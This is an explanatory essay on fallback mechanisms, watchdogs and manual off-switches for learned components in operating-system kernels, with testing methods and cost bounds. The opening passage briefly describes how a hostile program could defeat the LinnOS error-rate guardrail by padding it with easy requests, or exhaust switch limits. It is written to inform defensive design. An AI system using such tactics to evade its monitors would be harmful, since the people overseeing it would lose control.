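A hostile program can also prevent a fallback that should happen. If a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 requests, the program can send another 1,000 easy requests that the model gets right. This lowers the error rate to 5%, which the LinnOS rule accepts. The Alan Turing Institute warns more generally that an attack may stay within every limit while the damage accumulates.

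Saxena and colleagues want protection against programs that force frequent retraining. The same concern applies to frequent switching, since moving every task to another scheduler takes time. Limiting switches per hour would reduce the time lost, but an attacker could use up the allowed switches to keep the model off or on.

### Telling users and giving them a switch

Microsoft's design guidance on AI fallbacks says users may not notice a switch if the AI and the fallback perform similarly. If users would notice, it suggests that designers consider telling them or letting them switch themselves, particularly in early versions of a product, in high-stakes uses and for expert users. Some people may prefer a familiar method to a more accurate one. Microsoft also warns against fallbacks that start too late or interrupt people too often, and against handing control to a person who doesn't know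 what to do next.

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the people who use an AI system to make decisions from the people those decisions affect. This distinction matters for an operating system because, on a cloud server, the administrator runs the AI component and customers experience its effects without seeing it. A customer gains little from hearing that a processor returned to its normal speed for five seconds. But a customer who rents fewer machines because overclocking covers the busy periods needs to know when overclocking will be unavailable for an hour.

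Administrators need to know about every fallback, because one that works smoothly can hide a broken model for months. In AKTS, a jump to an empty policy slot raises no error, so Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh had to add counters to find out which path the kernel had taken. Without them, an administrator might believe the model was choosing policies when the kernel was using Linux's default method every time. sched_ext is easier to inspect. According to *Extensible Scheduler Class*, one file shows whether a BPF scheduler is on, another gives its name, and a third shows whether it controls a particular task.

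A manual switch is also the natural way to meet a legal duty to let people stop a high-risk system. It should work without the AI component's help, and the automatic return rule must not override it. If an administrator turns a model off during an investigation and the error rate then falls below 3%, the model should stay off. The kernel therefore has to record who or what turned the model off and, if it was a person, let only someone with the same authority turn it back on. Turning the model on by hand is riskier, because an administrator may do so to recover lost performance while the original fault is still there, so the automatic triggers should stay active afterward.

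## How a fallback can be verified

Manual switches and automatic triggers are useful only if the fallback works once it takes over. Showing that it will requires evidence for four separate claims:

- **Timing.** The trigger fires early enough to prevent the harm.
- **Loss of control.** After the switch, the AI component can no longer affect the machine.
- **Inherited state.** The fallback can start from whatever queues, locks and settings the AI component has left behind.
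- **Load.** The fallback can handle the work that arrives after it takes over.

A design can satisfy one claim and fail another. In early versions of sched_ext, the stall watchdog could detect a bad scheduler on time even when bypass mode could not start. After SmartOverclock crashes, it makes no more decisions, but ending its control also requires undoing the last processor speed it set.

### Proofs and checks before loading

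A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Proofs work well for timing because the calculation may need only a few numbers, as in the temperature example for the Simplex architecture. Proofs about load tend to be conditional, like the one for Mao and colleagues' load balancer, which assumes the servers can keep up with demand.

Luckcuck distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it fulfils its intended purpose. A proof helps with verification. Someone could prove that Linux always removes a scheduler within 45 seconds of a stall, but 45 seconds would still be far too long for a video call.

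Automatic checks before loading give some evidence about loss of control. The BPF verifier lets a scheduler call only certain kernel functions, so developers can more easily find and block every way the scheduler can affect other tasks. But the verifier doesn't examine sched_ext's fallback, which is ordinary kernel code.

A program that passes the verifier may still behave unexpectedly when it runs. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh therefore attached a scheduler, ran eight worker programs, and counted how often their dispatcher reached the intended policy. The dispatcher reached it in all 64,160 calls.

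### Fault injection and stress tests

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose and observing what happens. It can test the real code for timing and loss of control, but it is easy to inject the symptom of a failure without its cause. The Amazon Web Services article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the example of a program that tries a second way of getting memory when the first fails. A test can force the first request to fail, but in real use the request would probably fail because the machine had run out of memory, and the second method might then fail too.

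A worst-case stress test, such as the one Heo ran on a 192-processor server, recreates the conditions of a failure as well as its symptom. It is the most direct way to test how a fallback handles inherited state and load, if the tester has chosen the right worst case.

Simulation can make such tests cheaper. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that testers had found in the field. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one.

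The number of trials matters too. If each independent trial has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After 300 successes in a row, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. By the same standard, a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

Repeating one test many times does not replace varying the conditions. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh's 60,217 calls to an empty policy slot are strong evidence that this particular call is harmless. But they tested only one fault on one machine, and the BPF scheduler controlled only the programs assigned to it, while the normal scheduler ran everything else.

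Testing time grows quickly as more conditions are varied. Ten kinds of fault, five levels of load and four types of server make 200 combinations. At 300 one-minute trials each, testing them would take about 42 days on one machine, not counting faults that occur in pairs.

Good performance from the AI component is no evidence that its fallback works. The schedulers that *MorphSched* accepted stayed stable throughout the benchmarks, so the kernel never had to remove one under load in those runs. Zheng and colleagues designed SchedCP to test each scheduler in a virtual machine, which may catch a bad scheduler but does not test the circuit breaker that would remove one later.

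The main cases used these methods:

| Case | Evidence for the fallback | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex pendulum | Calculated region, simulated edge states, a physical push | A fault in the shared hypervisor or chip |
| Load balancer | Conditional proof, simulation with sudden changes | Live servers |
| SOL | Fault injection on a real server | A crashed agent, CleanUp, several faults at once |
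| LinnOS guardrail | One plot of latency | Repeat runs, return of the model |
| sched_ext | Fault injection, worst-case stress tests | No reported test of the July 2026 lockup handler |
| SchedCP | None reported for the circuit breaker | The circuit breaker |
| AKTS | Policies verified before loading, calls to an empty slot | Recovery from a valid but poor choice |
| Linux machine-learning library | None | All four claims |

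### Failures that the model, monitor and fallback share

A backup adds less protection than it seems to if the same fault can disable both the backup and the component it replaces. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) gives the example of an oven with two control computers that read the same temperature sensor. If the sensor fails, both computers give the same wrong result. A second sensor removes that weakness, though the computers may still share others.

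SmartOverclock has a similar weakness. Its model and both of its main checks rely on processor counters, so all three could be wrong if a counter measures something different on a new processor. SOL could also treat an expired prediction as fresh if the system clock jumped backwards.

sched_ext's developers found that a shared lock or processor can stop a fallback even when every measurement is correct. Lack of processor time can also trip a watchdog falsely. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how overloaded servers run out of processor time and fail their health checks. A watchdog that reacted by switching to a slower heuristic would make the overload worse.

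A small share of common failures can cancel out most of the benefit of a reliable fallback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned policy fails once every 100 days and its fallback fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 274 years. Now suppose that 1% of the policy's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback:

chance that the fallback fails when needed = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

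The AI component and its fallback now fail together about once in 25 years, mostly because of a shared cause. Making the fallback ten times more reliable in every other respect would extend that only to 27 years, so removing the shared cause would help far more.

Running the fallback on separate hardware, as in Bak and colleagues' System-Level Simplex, removes many shared causes of failure, but the AI component and its fallback may still depend on the same sensor or power supply. A tester can look for the remaining shared causes by listing everything the fallback needs and testing it with each item taken away. For a kernel fallback, the tester could fill the memory, hold a lock, keep every processor busy or change the system clock.

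### Why an unused fallback decays

A fallback that passed every test when it was installed can become inadequate without any change to its code. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second with a learned policy and 800 with the old heuristic. When the model is installed, 700 requests arrive each second, and either policy can handle them. A year later, traffic has grown to 900 requests a second. The model can still handle the load, so nobody notices that the heuristic no longer can. If the watchdog then switches to the heuristic, the backlog grows by 100 requests a second and reaches 6,000 after a minute.

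New hardware can have the same effect. For example, the first version of sched_ext's bypass mode could jam on machines with several processor sockets. Developers also change the code around the fallback. AWS warns that a bug in a rarely used path can stay hidden for months or years, and that the engineers who wrote the path may have forgotten how it works by the time the bug appears.

AWS illustrates this with an outage at Amazon around 2001. The shopping website showed a shipping speed for each product. The web servers read the speeds from local caches because the database that held them could not handle the traffic. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The direct queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they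 needed the same database. Without the fallback, the pages would only have lacked shipping speeds.

AWS concludes that Amazon should almost never use fallbacks, and asks why anyone would keep a less reliable main path if the backup is more reliable. A reasonable answer for a learned kernel policy is that the heuristic may be slower but more predictable. A kernel also can't omit scheduling the way a web page can omit a shipping speed. The warning about load still applies, since a heuristic that does more work per request could overload a machine that already has problems.

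An off-switch can also fail. Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects web traffic, describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when its engineers turned off an internal testing tool. They used a "killswitch" that had worked in several earlier incidents, but they had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code tried to read the rule's results, found none, and returned errors to visitors. The bug had gone unnoticed for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

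Saxena and colleagues' LinnOS guardrail could fail in the same way as these two outages, although neither outage involved an AI component in an operating system. Once the guardrail turns the model off, any other code that expects a prediction must work without one. A test that checks only whether the model has stopped would miss a failure in that code.

### Rehearsal in service

Using the fallback regularly is the best protection against decay. AWS recommends running the main and backup paths continuously and sometimes choosing the backup's answer at random, so that engineers learn quickly if either stops working. Some operating-system designs already get part of this benefit. Orca's conventional layer runs continuously, and Linux enters bypass mode whenever it loads or unloads a BPF scheduler.

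For a learned policy, an administrator could switch each server to the heuristic for an hour a month. That is about 0.14% of the time, so a heuristic that is 20% slower would reduce average performance by only 0.03%. The hour should include busy periods, because a test at night would not reveal that the fallback can no longer handle the daytime load. Starting with a few servers is safer in case the fallback can't handle that load.

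Switching a healthy server to its fallback tests load and loss of control. It gives little evidence about the trigger's timing, because there is no fault to detect, or about inherited state, because the queues are in good order. Rehearsing on one server at a time would also have missed Amazon's problem, which appeared only when many caches failed together.

Staff also need to practice using a fallback. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company's engineers relied on its own products to reach their repair tools, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed using it on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 staff.

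### Limiting the cost of a bad prediction

For some decisions, a designer can limit the harm from bad predictions without relying on a switch. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a prediction while guaranteeing a limit on how bad the result can be if the prediction is wrong. The guarantee comes from the decision rule itself, so the system doesn't need to detect the mistake.

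A standard example is ski rental, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose each day between renting skis and buying them. Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* that choosing when to put an idle device to sleep has the same form. Staying awake uses energy continuously, like renting, while going to sleep commits the device to using a one-off amount of energy to wake up, like buying.

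Suppose a device uses 1 unit of energy for each idle millisecond awake and none asleep, and waking it uses 100 units. With perfect foresight, it would sleep at once if the idle period would last more than 100 milliseconds, and otherwise stay awake. Without a prediction, it can stay awake for 100 milliseconds and then sleep, which never uses more than twice as much energy as perfect foresight would.

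With a prediction, the designer chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ places more trust in the model:

- If the model predicts at least 100 milliseconds of idleness, sleep after λ × 100 milliseconds.
- If it predicts less, sleep after 100 / λ milliseconds.

At λ = 0.5, the device sleeps after 50 or 200 milliseconds:

| Prediction | Actual idle period | Energy used | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
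| Long | 1,000 ms | 50 + 100 = 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Long | Just over 50 ms | 50 + 100 = 150 | 50 | 3 |
| Short | 60 ms | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Short | 1,000 ms | 200 + 100 = 300 | 100 | 3 |

In general, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is right and 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. These limits are 1.5 and 3 at λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 at λ = 0.1. Trusting the model more means choosing a smaller λ, which raises the limit for wrong predictions.

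Small errors have a tighter limit:

cost / optimum ≤ 1 + λ + error / ((1 − λ) × optimum)

If the model predicts 110 milliseconds and the device is idle for 90, the limit is 1.5 + 20 / 45 = 1.94. The actual ratio is 150 / 90 = 1.67.

The prediction saves energy only if it is accurate enough. Suppose half of all idle periods last 60 milliseconds and half last 1,000, and the model is equally accurate for both. The rule without a prediction uses 130 units of energy per period on average. At λ = 0.5, the rule with a prediction uses 105 units when the model is right and 225 when it is wrong, so the model must be right more than about 79% of the time to save energy. Following the model blindly uses 80 units when it is right and 550 when it is wrong, so this uses less energy than the λ = 0.5 rule only if the model is right more than about 93% of the time.

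Antoniadis and colleagues extended the method to devices with several sleep states, including processors. Over a long series of idle periods, their algorithm's expected energy use is close to the minimum possible if the predictions are perfect, and at most about 1.58 times the minimum however bad they are. The algorithm chooses sleep times partly at random and learns how much trust in the predictions works best. The guarantee also allows a fixed extra amount of energy, which matters less as the series grows. They tested the algorithm on synthetic data. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) evaluated newer ski-rental rules on recorded idle periods, using the power states of an IBM mobile hard drive.

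Similar limits exist for caches. Zhao and colleagues describe a method called Guard that can be added to certain learned caching policies. With perfect predictions, the policy still has as few cache misses as possible. With bad ones, the expected number is at most

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) + 2

times the minimum for a cache that holds k pages. For 100 pages, that is about 12.4. The best randomised method without predictions has a limit of about 5.2, so Guard accepts a worse worst case in exchange for the chance of a perfect result.

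### What a cost bound leaves out

The sleep rule limits the energy wasted by a wrong prediction only if the software carries out the rule correctly. If the code that should put the device to sleep hangs, the device stays awake and wastes energy without limit. If a driver bug prevents the device from waking, the energy limit doesn't help. The limit also doesn't cover the delay while a device wakes up, so a rule could save energy and still make a program miss a deadline.

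Running the model also uses energy, which such bounds usually exclude. If each prediction uses 10 units, a correctly predicted 5-millisecond idle period uses 15 units in total, three times the optimum.

A bound for one component also doesn't apply to the whole machine. Suppose a scheduler spreads work out so that the device has ten idle periods of 90 milliseconds. The sleep rule's best choice is to stay awake, which uses 900 units. If the scheduler had grouped the work, there could have been a single 900-millisecond idle period, for which the best choice would use 100 units. The sleep rule can meet its bound in both cases, because the bound compares it only with the best choice for the idle periods it receives.

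Zhao and colleagues warn that a circuit breaker or fallback does not get this kind of guarantee just by monitoring performance or running a conventional algorithm alongside the learned one. For example, switching between two caching policies can itself cause misses because each policy would have kept different pages, and a proof has to count those misses.

Cloudflare's earlier outage, in November 2025, began with a failed rollout of a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. The cause was data that Cloudflare's software could not read. A bound on the cost of wrong classifications would not have prevented this software fault. Under the company's new procedures, the software would reject such data and keep using the old configuration, or let traffic through if no old configuration was available.
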